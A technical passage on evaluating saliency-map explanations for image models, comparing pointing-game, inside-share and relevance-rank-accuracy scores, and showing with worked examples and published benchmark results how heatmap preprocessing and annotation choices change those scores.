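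Quantus describes relevance rank accuracy in one line on PyPI, without a tie rule, and its *User guidelines* caution that its metrics may differ from the original authors' versions. The guidelines recommend scoring a random explanation as a control. That is a sensible general check on the metric, but a heatmap of random decimals has practically no ties, so a constant heatmap is a better test of how ties are broken. The constant heatmap can be scored with an annotation covering the upper half of the image, then with one covering the lower half. Random tie-breaking gives about 0.5 both times, whereas a stable sort followed by a reversal gives 0 and then 1.

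An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the formula for the expected score, or by adding random noise smaller than the smallest gap between two different values, computing the score, and averaging over several repetitions. The functions in xaitimesynth that measure the area under a curve don't need to break ties, because they lower a threshold through the heatmap's distinct values and let in all pixels with the same value together. For the loose box, the area under the curve of the fraction of the box let in against the fraction of the background let in is 0.738. This area is a different measure from relevance rank accuracy because it uses the whole ranking, not just the top K pixels.

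In an empty (all-zero) heatmap, all pixels tie. Arras and colleagues discarded the images for which Grad-CAM produced an empty heatmap, and Arras's code stops at one before ranking the pixels. xaitimesynth computes the inside share and relevance rank accuracy in separate functions. For an empty heatmap, the first returns 0, while the second returns a score that depends on the arbitrary order of the pixels. With random tie-breaking, that score would on average equal the annotation's share of the image, so an empty heatmap could appear to have located part of a large object. Anyone reporting both scores should check for empty heatmaps beforehand and treat them the same way in each.

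## Comparing peak, share and rank scores on the same heatmaps

One extreme pixel can make the three scores disagree. In the 10 by 10 example, the peak is on the object, the box's inside share is 0.524 and its relevance rank accuracy is 1. Suppose one pixel outside the box rises from 0.5 to 40.5. It becomes the heatmap's highest pixel, so the pointing game (played without a margin) changes from a hit to a miss. The heatmap's total grows from 84 to 124 while the relevance in the box stays at 44, so the share falls to 44/124 = 0.355. The rank score only falls to 19/20 = 0.95, because the outlier displaces just one box pixel from the top 20.

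The table adds some other changes to the original heatmap. All scores are for the box.

| Change to the heatmap | Pointing game | Inside share | Relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | hit | 0.524 | 1 |
| One outside pixel raised from 0.5 to 3.5 | miss | 0.506 | 0.95 |
| One outside pixel raised from 0.5 to 40.5 | miss | 0.355 | 0.95 |
| One object pixel raised from 3 to 43 | hit | 0.677 | 1 |
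| 1 added to every pixel | hit | 0.348 | 1 |
| Every pixel set to 0 except one on the object | hit | 1 | 0.23 (ties broken at random) |

In the pointing game, an outside pixel at 3.5 lowers the score as much as one at 40.5, but the inside share drops much more for the pixel at 40.5. The rank score drops by 1/K for each outside pixel in the top K.

The effect is similar at full size. If 500 pixels outside the box, about 1% of a 224 by 224 heatmap, rise to 100 times the average value, the heatmap's total roughly doubles and the share inside the box roughly halves. With a box of 10,000 pixels, the rank score falls by at most 0.05.

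Outliers can also raise the share. When the extreme pixel is on the object, the share rises to 0.677, although the other 99 pixels are unchanged.

A low share can have different causes. Adding 1 to every pixel brightens the whole background and gives a share of 0.348, almost the same as the 0.355 from the outside outlier, where only one pixel is too bright. The pointing game separates the two cases because the peak stays on the object when the background rises evenly but moves to the outlier when there is one.

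### A correct peak over a bright background

Some explanation methods produce an even background by design. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapts RISE to object detectors, which output boxes with class labels. The adapted method, D-RISE, covers random parts of the image with thousands of masks and runs the detector on each masked image. It weights each mask by the similarity between the detection being explained and the closest match in the masked image. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

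Each mask leaves about half of the image visible and the weights are never negative, so a pixel that has no effect on the detection still collects about half of the total weight. Suppose there are 4,000 masks, and the similarity averages 0.6 when an object pixel is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. Each pixel is visible in about 2,000 masks, so the object pixel's value is about 2,000 × 0.6 = 1,200. For a background pixel with no influence, the similarity averages 0.4, so its value is about 2,000 × 0.4 = 800.

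If the box covers a tenth of the image and all its pixels have the value 1,200, the inside share is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1200}{0.1 \times 1200 + 0.9 \times 800} = 0.143$$

This heatmap separates the box from the background perfectly, so it scores a hit in the pointing game and 1 for relevance rank accuracy. But its share is only slightly above the 0.1 of a uniform heatmap. More masks would smooth out random speckle but would not remove this constant background.

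Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, measured both scores for D-RISE heatmaps explaining the detections of YOLOX-l, a one-stage detector, on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. The heatmap's peak was inside the object's box 86% of the time, but the box held only 18.4% of the energy. Their own method, G-CAME, scored 98% and 67.1%.

They concluded that G-CAME drastically reduces noise. However, G-CAME multiplies the activation maps by a bell-shaped weight centred on the detected object, so relevance far from the object is close to zero regardless of which parts of the image the detector used. Its high share is therefore partly a result of this weighting. Some of D-RISE's relevance outside the box may also be correct, because Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors use an object's surroundings, such as ski poles when detecting skis.

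The contrast is even stronger for tiny objects, which Nguyen and colleagues define as those whose predicted box covers at most 0.5% of the image. The validation set has more than 8,000 of them.

| Method | Pointing game, all objects | Inside share, all objects | Pointing game, tiny objects | Inside share, tiny objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.86 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| G-CAME | 0.98 | 0.671 | 0.158 | 0.261 |

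On tiny objects, G-CAME's inside share is 29 times D-RISE's, but their pointing scores differ by only three points. D-RISE's peak lands in the boxes of these objects far more often than a random pixel, which would do so at most 0.5% of the time. Its share alone would wrongly suggest that it can barely locate them. The pointing scores in the two halves of the table cannot be compared with each other, because for tiny objects Nguyen and colleagues checked all the pixels tied for the highest value instead of a single one.

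### Share and rank on CLEVR-XAI

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark compares the inside share and relevance rank accuracy in the most detail. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each showing 3 to 10 geometric objects at random places on a plain grey surface. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and they often overlap. The network has to answer a question about the image.

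The 39,761 simple questions each ask about one property of one object, such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere. The 100,000 complex questions can involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, so several objects may matter and more than one choice of mask is reasonable. To get exact masks, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for every object.

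This design avoids two weaknesses of ordinary photographs. The target can be anywhere in the image, so a method that always highlights the centre scores badly. Different questions about the same image also have different targets, so a method that highlights every object cannot score well on all of them.

The model is a Relation Network. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, and a second network encodes the question. Further layers compare the grid cells in pairs, taking the question into account, and pick one of 28 answers. Arras and colleagues trained the network on the original CLEVR images, which come with about 700,000 questions. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored heatmaps only for correct answers.

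Arras and colleagues also tried several variants and settings of each explanation method on the simple questions, and reported the best result on those same questions. The settings matter a lot for some methods. Integrated gradients needs a baseline image to start from. With the usual black baseline, it scored only 0.27 on both measures, but with a baseline in the average colour of the training images, it scored 0.71 for mass and 0.53 for rank. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy with the settings its inventors suggested. The published scores are therefore the best these methods achieved when their heatmaps could be checked against known answers, which is impossible when explaining an ordinary model, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge.

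The table gives the mean scores for the simple questions, with a mask of the single target object. The standard deviation across questions is in brackets.

| Method | Relevance mass accuracy | Relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 (0.17) | 0.72 (0.15) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 (0.27) | 0.53 (0.18) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 (0.33) | 0.49 (0.19) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.14) |
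| Gradient | 0.49 (0.35) | 0.34 (0.18) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.23) |

The two measures put the methods in nearly the same order. The full results cover 11 methods, or 55 pairs, and the two measures disagree about which method is better in only two pairs. SmoothGrad scores higher than guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps) on mass but lower than both on rank. Four more pairs tie on one of the measures. The order was also largely the same for the complex questions.

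The gaps between methods are less consistent across measures. Integrated gradients leads guided backpropagation by 0.13 on mass, but the two tie on rank.

Mass accuracy varies more from question to question for every method except Grad-CAM. The standard deviation for plain gradients is 0.35, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many of these heatmaps must therefore have almost all or almost none of their relevance on the target. We would expect this if a few very strong pixels held most of the relevance, because the score would then depend on where those pixels lie.

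Part of the difference may come from how Arras and colleagues prepared the heatmaps. For each measure, they merged the colour channels in the way that suited it best. For mass, this usually meant squaring the values, which makes strong pixels even more dominant. A method's scores in the two columns therefore do not always come from identical heatmaps.

Rank scores sometimes vary more than mass scores, as with Grad-CAM (0.23 against 0.10), which has no colour channels to merge. Its median rank score is 0.01 and its mean is 0.17. In about half the cases, practically none of its strongest pixels are on the target, and in the other half the average score must be about a third. This is probably because Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob much larger than most targets. The strongest part of the blob either lands on the object or misses it, so the rank score varies widely, but most of the relevance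 is in the background either way.

### When a few pixels decide the share

Schulz and colleagues rejected the inside share for their ImageNet test because of extreme values. On ResNet-50, plain gradients had scored best by that measure.

They reported the rank score instead, for 11,849 images whose boxes covered less than 33% of the picture. Plain gradients, which had come first under the other measure, scored 0.259 on ResNet-50. This was the lowest score of all the explanation methods they tested and not far above the 0.167 of random heatmaps. Grad-CAM scored 0.465, and the best version of their own method scored 0.620.

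The two results can both be right, because the share mostly reflected the few strongest pixels and the rank score mostly reflected the rest. For gradients to have the highest average share, their strongest pixels must usually have been inside the box, as in the example where one object pixel rises to 43. The order of the thousands of other pixels was not much better than random.

Dropping the share also helped Schulz and colleagues' own method, which won on the rank score but evidently not on the share. However, another of their tests, which uses no boxes, supports their low opinion of plain gradients. They replaced image tiles with a constant value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two class-score curves. With 8-by-8-pixel tiles on ResNet-50, random heatmaps scored 0.000, plain gradients 0.002 and Grad-CAM 0.536.

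Extreme pixels do not always give gradients the highest score. In the Score-CAM experiment on VGG16, plain gradients had the second-lowest inside share of the eight methods. On CLEVR-XAI, they ranked eighth of 11 methods on both measures. The problem seems to depend on the network and on how the heatmap is prepared, so it needs checking in each evaluation.

Grad-CAM's position varies even more between studies. It had the second-highest rank score of the existing methods that Schulz and colleagues tested on ResNet-50, but the lowest on CLEVR-XAI. The network and the images can affect a method's position more than the choice between share and rank scores.

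### Compact masks against smooth blobs

Peak and share scores can also rank two methods in opposite orders, even without extreme pixels. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods on the ImageNet validation set using the pointing game and the energy-based pointing game. The methods included extremal perturbation, a 2019 method that produces almost all-or-nothing masks. Each cell in the table gives the pointing accuracy and then the inside share, both in percent.

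| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.8 / 33.3 | 64.8 / 32.0 |
| Score-CAM | 68.7 / 32.4 | 68.2 / 33.4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 64.8 / 38.2 | 62.7 / 36.1 |
| Opti-CAM | 59.4 / 30.5 | 61.4 / 30.7 |
| Fake-CAM | 99.8 / 28.5 | 99.8 / 28.5 |

On ResNet-50, extremal perturbation scores 4.9 points higher than Grad-CAM on energy share but 5.0 points lower in the pointing game. VGG16 shows the same reversal, with smaller gaps.

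A plausible explanation is the shape of the heatmaps. An extremal perturbation mask is close to zero outside a compact region, so little of its relevance falls on the background. But the values within that region are nearly equal, so small differences decide where the peak is. Grad-CAM's heatmap has a clear peak, which is on the object more often, but its values fall off gradually into the background, which lowers the share.

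The other localisation measures in the comparison fit this explanation. Extremal perturbation has the highest share on both networks, but on ResNet-50 it has the lowest F1 score (37.5, against 49.8 for Grad-CAM), which combines precision and recall. A compact mask that covers only part of the object would produce this result, since the inside share doesn't penalise missing parts. Grad-CAM might well have scored higher than extremal perturbation on relevance rank accuracy, which does penalise them, but the comparison doesn't include that measure.

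Fake-CAM is a dummy heatmap whose pixels are all 1 except for one corner pixel, which is 0. It doesn't depend on the image, but it gets almost perfect pointing accuracy. Nearly all its pixels tie for the highest value, and choosing one of them at random would give a hit only about 28.5% of the time, so the evaluation must count a hit whenever any of the tied pixels is in the box. This rule doesn't affect heatmaps with a unique peak, but it raises the scores of flat ones.

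The dummy method, Fake-CAM, gains no advantage under the inside share. Its 28.5% is the average fraction of the image that the boxes cover, so it serves as a baseline for a heatmap with no information. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's share is only 4.8 points above this baseline, and extremal perturbation's is 9.7 points above it.

Opti-CAM, proposed by Zhang, Torres and colleagues, does worse than the other real methods on both scores. They did not regard this as a failure, because masking an image with an Opti-CAM heatmap lowers the class score by only 1.5% on average on ResNet-50, compared with 12.2% for Grad-CAM. But Opti-CAM has an advantage in this test because it chooses its weights to keep the masked image's score high, as co-author Sicre acknowledges in the talk *Visual interpretability* (2023).

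The scores disagree less when the heatmaps have similar shapes. In the Weighting Game experiment, Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six methods on four networks, which gives 60 pairs of methods to compare. One pair tied on both scores. The inside share and the pointing game ranked the two methods in opposite orders in only 7 of the other 59 pairs. Three of those seven pairs are on ResNet50 and include guided backpropagation, the only method tested that is not a variant of class activation maps. In the other four, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other on both scores.

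### Choosing which scores to report

The pointing game suits applications that need only one location, such as placing a marker on a suspected tumour for a doctor to look at.

The inside share is most useful when the values have a meaning beyond their order. With integrated gradients, for example, the values add up to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. If they are all positive, an inside share of 0.8 means that the method attributes 80% of that difference to the object. This interpretation no longer holds if the values are squared. In a D-RISE heatmap, the constant background comes from how the method works and contains little information about the image, so the share is hard to interpret unless the evaluator removes the background first.

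Relevance rank accuracy is the safer choice when only the order of the values is meaningful or when a few pixels have extreme values. It is less suitable if the model may be using only a small part of the object.

One score may be enough to compare variants of the same method, since their heatmaps tend to have similar shapes. A comparison of different kinds of method, such as gradients and class activation maps, should include at least the inside share and relevance rank accuracy. If the two give the same order, the result does not depend on this choice. If they don't, the pattern of the scores can help to find the cause:

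- A low share with a high rank score suggests a bright background or a few outliers outside the object. In the first case the pointing game will usually still give a hit, and in the second it will usually give a miss.
- A high share with a low rank score suggests that the relevance is concentrated on a small part of the object, or that a few extreme pixels there dominate the total.

Outliers are also easy to check for directly by computing the share of total relevance in the strongest 1% of pixels. In the original 10 by 10 heatmap, that is one pixel, which holds 3/84, or 3.6%, of the total. After the outside pixel rises to 40.5, it is the strongest and holds 40.5/124, or 33%.

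Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, report two scores for each heatmap: relevance rank accuracy and a score they call Dual-Polarity Precision. The second extends the inside share to heatmaps with negative values by measuring how much of the positive relevance is inside the mask and how much of the negative relevance is outside it. They compared 11 networks of different sizes on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, using five explanation methods. Larger networks did not score better in most of their statistical comparisons.

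When masks are small, a high value is easier to get on the negative part of the new score than on the positive part. In one of the X-ray collections, the masks cover only 1.4% of the image on average. A heatmap of random values would have about 1.4% of its positive relevance inside the mask and about 98.6% of its negative relevance outside it. A high value for the negative part is therefore almost automatic on these images, so readers need to see the two parts separately.

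## Preparing the heatmap before scoring

The scores need one non-negative number per pixel at the size of the image, which most explanation methods don't directly produce. The evaluator has to deal with negative values, merge the colour channels and enlarge coarse grids, and many evaluators also rescale or blur the result. Each of these steps can change the inside share by tens of percentage points, even though the model and the explanation stay the same.

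### Negative values

Integrated gradients and some forms of relevance propagation can give a pixel a negative value, meaning the pixel counted against the class. If these values stay in the heatmap, the inside share can leave the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the relevance inside the annotation adds up to +10, and the relevance outside consists of +4 and −8. The total is 6, so the inside share is 10/6 = 1.67. With −13 instead of −8, the share would be 10, and with −15 it would be −10. One such image can distort an average. If 99 images score 0.5 and one scores −10, the mean is 0.395.

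The usual remedies are to set negative values to zero or to take absolute values. In the example, setting them to zero gives a score of 10/14 = 0.71, and taking absolute values gives 10/22 = 0.45.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) computed the energy-based pointing game with negative values set to zero in both the numerator and the denominator (*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*). The PyPI page of Quantus defines its Attribution Localisation score the same way, as the positive relevance inside the object divided by the total positive relevance.

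Whether to set negative values to zero depends on what the sign means. With integrated gradients, a negative pixel lowered the class score relative to the baseline image, so it makes sense to leave it out when locating evidence for the class. The sign of a plain gradient only indicates whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. The pixels of a black dog may well have negative gradients because a brighter dog would look less like its breed, and setting those gradients to zero would remove the dog from the heatmap.

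Dropping negative values can discard a lot of the heatmap. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also measured how much of the absolute relevance inside the box is positive, using 1,500 ImageNet images and a ResNet50. The positive share averaged 0.50 for plain gradients, so half of the relevance in the box was negative, and 0.51 for integrated gradients. It averaged 0.87 for their variant of integrated gradients, which starts from a nearby image that the network classifies differently instead of from a blank one. The inside shares of the three methods were much closer together, at 0.47, 0.50 and 0.54, because the negative values had been dropped before scoring.

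### Scoring the two signs separately

Cedro and Chlebus keep both signs. Their Dual-Polarity Precision is the average of two fractions:

$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\text{positive relevance inside the mask}}{\text{all positive relevance}} \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\text{negative relevance outside the mask}}{\text{all negative relevance}}$$

$$\text{Dual-Polarity Precision} = \frac{P_{\text{pos}} + P_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

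The score uses the absolute value of the negative relevance and adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero. In the example above, the positive fraction is 10/14 = 0.71, the negative fraction is 8/8 = 1, and the score is 0.86.

A heatmap with no negative values can score at most 0.5. Its negative fraction is zero divided by the tiny constant, which is 0, so the score is half the inside share. Grad-CAM heatmaps have no negative values because the method's last step removes negative totals. A Grad-CAM heatmap with 90% of its relevance on the object scores 0.45, while a heatmap of random positive and negative values scores about 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus point out this limit themselves. It makes the score unsuitable for ranking Grad-CAM against signed methods.

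The score has another property that is easier to overlook. If $s_+$ is the fraction of positive relevance inside the mask and $s_-$ the fraction of negative relevance inside it, then, ignoring the tiny constants,

$$\text{Dual-Polarity Precision} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2}$$

The score is 0.5 whenever the two fractions are equal, whatever their size. A gradient heatmap with 90% of each sign on the object scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as random values. The score therefore measures how well the two signs separate at the edge of the mask and may not reflect a strong concentration on the object. This may partly explain why nearly all the gradient-based methods in Cedro and Chlebus's experiments scored close to 0.5.

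Using this score also means assuming that evidence against a class should fall outside the object. That is plausible when the image contains a second animal, but a zebra's outline could reasonably count against "zebra" because horses share it. Reporting the two fractions side by side avoids this assumption.

### Merging the colour channels

Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to pool a pixel's three channel values into one, so they tried ten. The table shows the result of each on a two-pixel heatmap. The object pixel has channel values 3, −1 and −2, and the background pixel has 1, 1 and 1.

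| Pooling | Object pixel | Background pixel | Inside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then absolute value | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum, set to 0 if negative | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value (maximum norm) | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Square root of the sum of squares (Euclidean norm) | 3.74 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
| Sum of squares (squared Euclidean norm) | 14 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Negatives set to 0, then maximum norm | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
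| Negatives set to 0, then sum | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Negatives set to 0, then Euclidean norm | 3 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Negatives set to 0, then sum of squares | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The same explanation can score anything from 0 to 0.82, depending on the pooling. The two poolings at the top let positive and negative channel values cancel, which is reasonable for a method like integrated gradients, where the sum over the channels is the pixel's net contribution to the model's score. The other eight measure the size of the individual channel values, which can be large in every channel even when the pixel contributes nothing overall.

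On the CLEVR-XAI questions, the two pooling methods that use squares gave the best relevance mass accuracy, and the maximum norm gave the best relevance rank accuracy for every method with colour channels. After squaring, a pixel with ten times the value of another counts a hundred times as much. This concentrates the relevance in the highest-valued pixels, which raises the average mass accuracy if those pixels are usually on the target.

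Squaring the heatmap lowers the inside share when the largest values are outside the box. In the 10 by 10 example with one extreme pixel outside the box, squaring reduces the share from 0.355 to 0.065, since the box then holds 116 of a total of 1,776.

Values from the gradient methods were squared twice. For plain gradients, the variant with the best mass accuracy squared each gradient, and the best pooling method squared the values again. The published mass accuracy of 0.49 was therefore computed from the fourth powers of the gradients. A pixel with ten times the gradient counts 10,000 times as much, which probably explains much of the large variation between questions. For the rank score, Arras and colleagues used the unsquared gradients and the maximum norm.

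### Rescaling

Papers often say that heatmaps were "normalised" without giving the formula. For example, in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) resize every heatmap and normalise it to the range from 0 to 1 before computing any score. Two common ways to reach that range affect the inside share differently. Dividing by the maximum leaves the share unchanged, but subtracting the minimum first and then dividing by the new maximum can change it greatly.

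In the 10 by 10 example, subtracting the minimum of 0.5 leaves values of 2.5 on the object, 0.5 on the rest of the box and 0 outside. The share of the energy inside the box rises from 0.524 to 1, and the share inside the mask rises from 0.429 to 30/34 = 0.882.

| Preparation | Inside share, box | Inside share, mask | Relevance rank accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.429 | 1 |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.524 | 0.429 | 1 |
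| Square | 0.853 | 0.794 | 1 |
| Square twice | 0.995 | 0.987 | 1 |
| Subtract the minimum | 1 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Subtract the minimum, then square | 1 | 0.974 | 1 |

Subtracting the minimum can give two almost identical heatmaps very different scores, because its effect depends on a single pixel. If one background pixel had a value of 0 instead of 0.5, the minimum would be 0 and the subtraction would change nothing. The box's share would then be 44/83.5 = 0.527 instead of 1.

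With signed heatmaps, subtracting the minimum has the opposite effect. Suppose one background pixel is −5. Subtracting −5 adds 5 to every pixel, and the box's share falls to 144/578.5 = 0.249, close to the 0.2 of a uniform heatmap. Setting the negative pixel to zero instead would have given 0.527. Code that scales the heatmap to the range from 0 to 1 before handling the signs can therefore make a good heatmap look almost uninformative, and it will raise no error because all the values are valid.

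There is a legitimate reason to subtract the constant background from D-RISE heatmaps. In the earlier example, with 1,200 in the box and 800 outside, subtracting 800 raises the share from 0.143 to 1. But D-RISE heatmaps also have random speckle, so the lowest pixel might be 740. Subtracting 740 leaves 460 in the box and 60 outside, which gives a share of only 0.46. An estimate based on many pixels, such as the median, would be more stable than the minimum if the object covers well under half the image. Any values below the median would then have to be set to zero.

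### Smoothing

Blurring a non-negative heatmap spreads relevance across the edge of the annotation. If all the relevance lies evenly on a square object, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4.5 pixels lowers the inside share from 1 to 0.93 for a square 100 pixels wide, to 0.83 for one 40 pixels wide and to 0.67 for one 20 pixels wide. The rank score should fall less, since most of the brightest pixels are still on the square.

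When a heatmap has both positive and negative values, the score also depends on whether the evaluator blurs it before or after removing the signs. Take an object of 100 pixels with a value of 3 on a background of 900 pixels that alternate between +1 and −1. Without blurring, taking absolute values gives a share of 300/1,200 = 0.25, and dropping negatives gives 300/750 = 0.40. If the evaluator blurs the heatmap first, the background values nearly cancel and the share is close to 1, except for the relevance that the blur spreads outside the object.

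Researchers often blur heatmaps in figures. Arras and colleagues blurred the heatmaps they overlaid on images, with a standard deviation of 2% of the image's size (about 4.5 pixels for a 224-pixel image), but only for display. A published overlay can therefore look much smoother than the heatmap used to compute the score beside it.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

For a 224 by 224 image, a class activation map is typically a 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid. Domeniconi and colleagues warn that enlarging this grid introduces artefacts and hides fine detail.

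The method used to enlarge the heatmap also affects the share. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose only one cell is lit and the object fills it exactly. If the evaluator copies the cell's value to all its pixels, the inside share is 1. Bilinear interpolation makes the value fall off gradually towards the centres of the neighbouring cells, so part of the relevance ends up outside the object and the share is only 0.56. For an object of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of the cell, the share is 0.39 with copying and 0.28 with bilinear interpolation, and a heatmap with one lit cell cannot score higher on that object.

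Grad-CAM's coarse grid limited its score on CLEVR-XAI. The network has four convolutional layers that each roughly halve the grid, reducing a 128 by 128 image to 7 by 7. Each cell covers about 334 pixels, while the small target objects average 189. Even if Grad-CAM had lit only the correct cell, with a square target of average size at its centre, bilinear interpolation would have limited the share to about 0.37. The mean share over all targets was only 0.09, so the coarse grid cannot be the only cause of the low score. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the mean share (mass accuracy) rose from 0.09 to 0.29, and mean rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Part of that rise is due to the larger area, since even a uniform heatmap scores higher on a larger object.

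Enlarging a heatmap with bicubic interpolation, a smoother alternative to bilinear, can create negative values next to a bright cell, even if the original grid had none. It is safest to check for negatives again just before scoring.

### Empty heatmaps

The share of energy inside the box or mask is undefined when the heatmap's total energy is zero. Setting negative values to zero causes this if the heatmap has no positive values, and subtracting the minimum causes it if all the values are equal.

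Besides the empty Grad-CAM heatmaps, Arras and colleagues discarded images for which the numerical calculation of integrated gradients did not reach a relative error below 0.01. When images are discarded separately for each method, the methods' averages may cover different images. If Grad-CAM tends to fail on difficult images, leaving those out only for Grad-CAM gives it an easier test.

A fairer evaluation either removes an image for all methods if any method produces an empty heatmap for it, or keeps every image and gives empty heatmaps a fixed score. A score of 0 treats an empty heatmap as a complete miss. A score equal to the area fraction of the box or mask treats it like a uniform heatmap, which also contains no information about location. Either score is defensible if the paper reports how many heatmaps were empty for each method.

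A tiny constant in the denominator can also affect heatmaps that are not empty if their gradients are very small, because squaring makes them smaller still. If the gradients are around 0.00001, their squares add up to about 0.000005 over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A constant of 0.000001 then lowers the inside share by about 17%. Dividing the heatmap by its maximum first matters only in this situation, where it makes the constant negligible.

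### Defaults in available code

Arras's code requires the user to choose a pooling method, and all six options return non-negative values. For a single-channel heatmap, the option that sums and removes negatives just drops the negative pixels, and the others take absolute values or squares. The choice of pooling therefore also determines how the code treats signs, even for greyscale images.

For two of its localisation scores, AUC and Focus, the Quantus documentation gives the defaults `abs=False` and `normalise=True`, so the package rescales the heatmap but keeps its signs unless the user asks for absolute values. The Quantus page on rescaling describes three functions. Two of them divide the heatmap by a single number, either the largest absolute value or the square root of the mean squared value, so they don't change the inside share. The third scales the heatmap to between −1 and 1, but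 the page doesn't give the formula. If it divides the positive values by the highest value and the negative ones by the size of the lowest, it changes the balance between the signs. With one pixel of +10 inside the annotation and pixels of +4 and −8 outside, this scaling would lower the share computed from absolute values from 0.45 to 0.42.

Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* warns that normalising or taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information in the explanation". Taking absolute values can skew the inside share, but dividing the heatmap by a positive constant does not. The tutorial also recommends checking a score's settings with `get_params`, and the output is worth saving with the results. Pooling needs a separate check because it can happen before the heatmap reaches the scoring function. For example, the code in another Quantus tutorial sums the gradients over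 the colour channels instead of keeping the largest absolute value.

### Fixing the choices before comparing methods

Arras and colleagues chose the best pooling for each method, so no method ranked lower because of an unsuitable preparation step. But the heatmaps compared this way may differ from the ones people look at.

For most evaluations, it is better to write down every step, in order, before computing any scores, and to apply the same steps to all methods. Each step should be justified by what the heatmap values mean. If a trial run is necessary, it should use images outside the final comparison. The evaluator can make an exception for one kind of method, such as taking absolute values for plain gradients, if they decide on it beforehand and report it.

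A complete description can be short: "We summed the colour channels, set negative values to zero, enlarged coarse grids with bilinear interpolation, and did not blur the heatmaps or subtract the minimum. Empty heatmaps scored 0, and we report how many there were." The evaluator should repeat the comparison with one other reasonable choice, such as taking absolute values, and report any two methods whose order changes.

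## Choosing the box or mask and how tight it should be

For a fixed heatmap with no negative values, enlarging the annotation can never lower the inside share, because the added pixels can only increase the numerator, while the denominator, the heatmap's total, stays the same. Relevance rank accuracy can rise or fall, because K grows with the annotation.

The table shows both scores for the 10 by 10 heatmap. The loose box extends one pixel beyond the original box on every side.

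| Annotation | Pixels | Inside share | Relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 12 | 0.429 | 1 |
| Box | 20 | 0.524 | 1 |
| Loose box | 42 | 0.655 | 0.62 (ties broken at random) |
| Whole image | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The rank score drops for the loose box because most of the 22 added places go to tied pixels outside it. Suppose *h* of the top *K* pixels are inside the annotation. If adding *m* pixels to the annotation adds *g* hits, the new score is (*h* + *g*)/(*K* + *m*). This is higher than the old score only if *g*/*m* is greater than *h*/*K*. A score of 0.9 therefore rises only if there are more than nine new hits for every ten pixels added.

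### Background inside the box

Scoring with a box counts the background in its corners as part of the object. Suppose heatmap A has 60% of its relevance on the object, 35% on the rest of the box and 5% outside. Heatmap B has 80% on the object, 3% on the rest of the box and 17% outside. A scores higher with the box (0.95 to 0.83), but B scores higher with a mask (0.80 to 0.60).

Class activation maps often look like A because their smooth blobs spill over the object's outline into the nearby background. Gradient maps can look more like B, with speckle scattered far from the object. Scoring with boxes therefore tends to help class activation maps when they are compared with gradient maps.

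The size of the effect depends on the box's tightness, the fraction of its pixels that belong to the object. A disc fills 79% of its box. A horizontal bar 100 pixels long and 10 wide fills all of its box, but when turned by 45 degrees, it needs a box about 78 pixels square and fills only 17% of it. In a 224 by 224 image, the turn enlarges the box from 2% to 12% of the image, so the share of a uniform heatmap's energy inside the box rises sixfold although the object has not changed size.

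The rank score has the opposite problem. If a heatmap covers the diagonal bar exactly and has only very faint noise elsewhere, its inside share is almost 1 with either annotation. But K for the box is about 6,050, so about 5,050 of the top K pixels must be noise. The expected rank accuracy is about 0.25 with the box, compared with 1 with the mask. A mask is most worth the extra effort for thin and diagonal objects, such as bicycles, fishing rods and outstretched birds.

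### The same heatmaps scored with boxes and masks

Two studies of object detectors each scored the same heatmaps with both boxes and masks, using images from COCO. *ODAM* (2023) introduced a method that gives each detected object its own heatmap by weighting the detector's activation maps by their gradients at each position. It tested the method on the detector FCOS. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* used 1,000 detections by DETR, a transformer-based detector. Its method, VX-CODE, divides the image into patches and looks for those whose removal or insertion affects the detection most. SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++ are versions of Grad-CAM for detectors.

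The last column is the mask share divided by the box share, which gives the fraction of the energy inside the boxes that falls on the objects.

| Detector | Method | Pointing game, box / mask (%) | Inside share, box / mask (%) | Mask share ÷ box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
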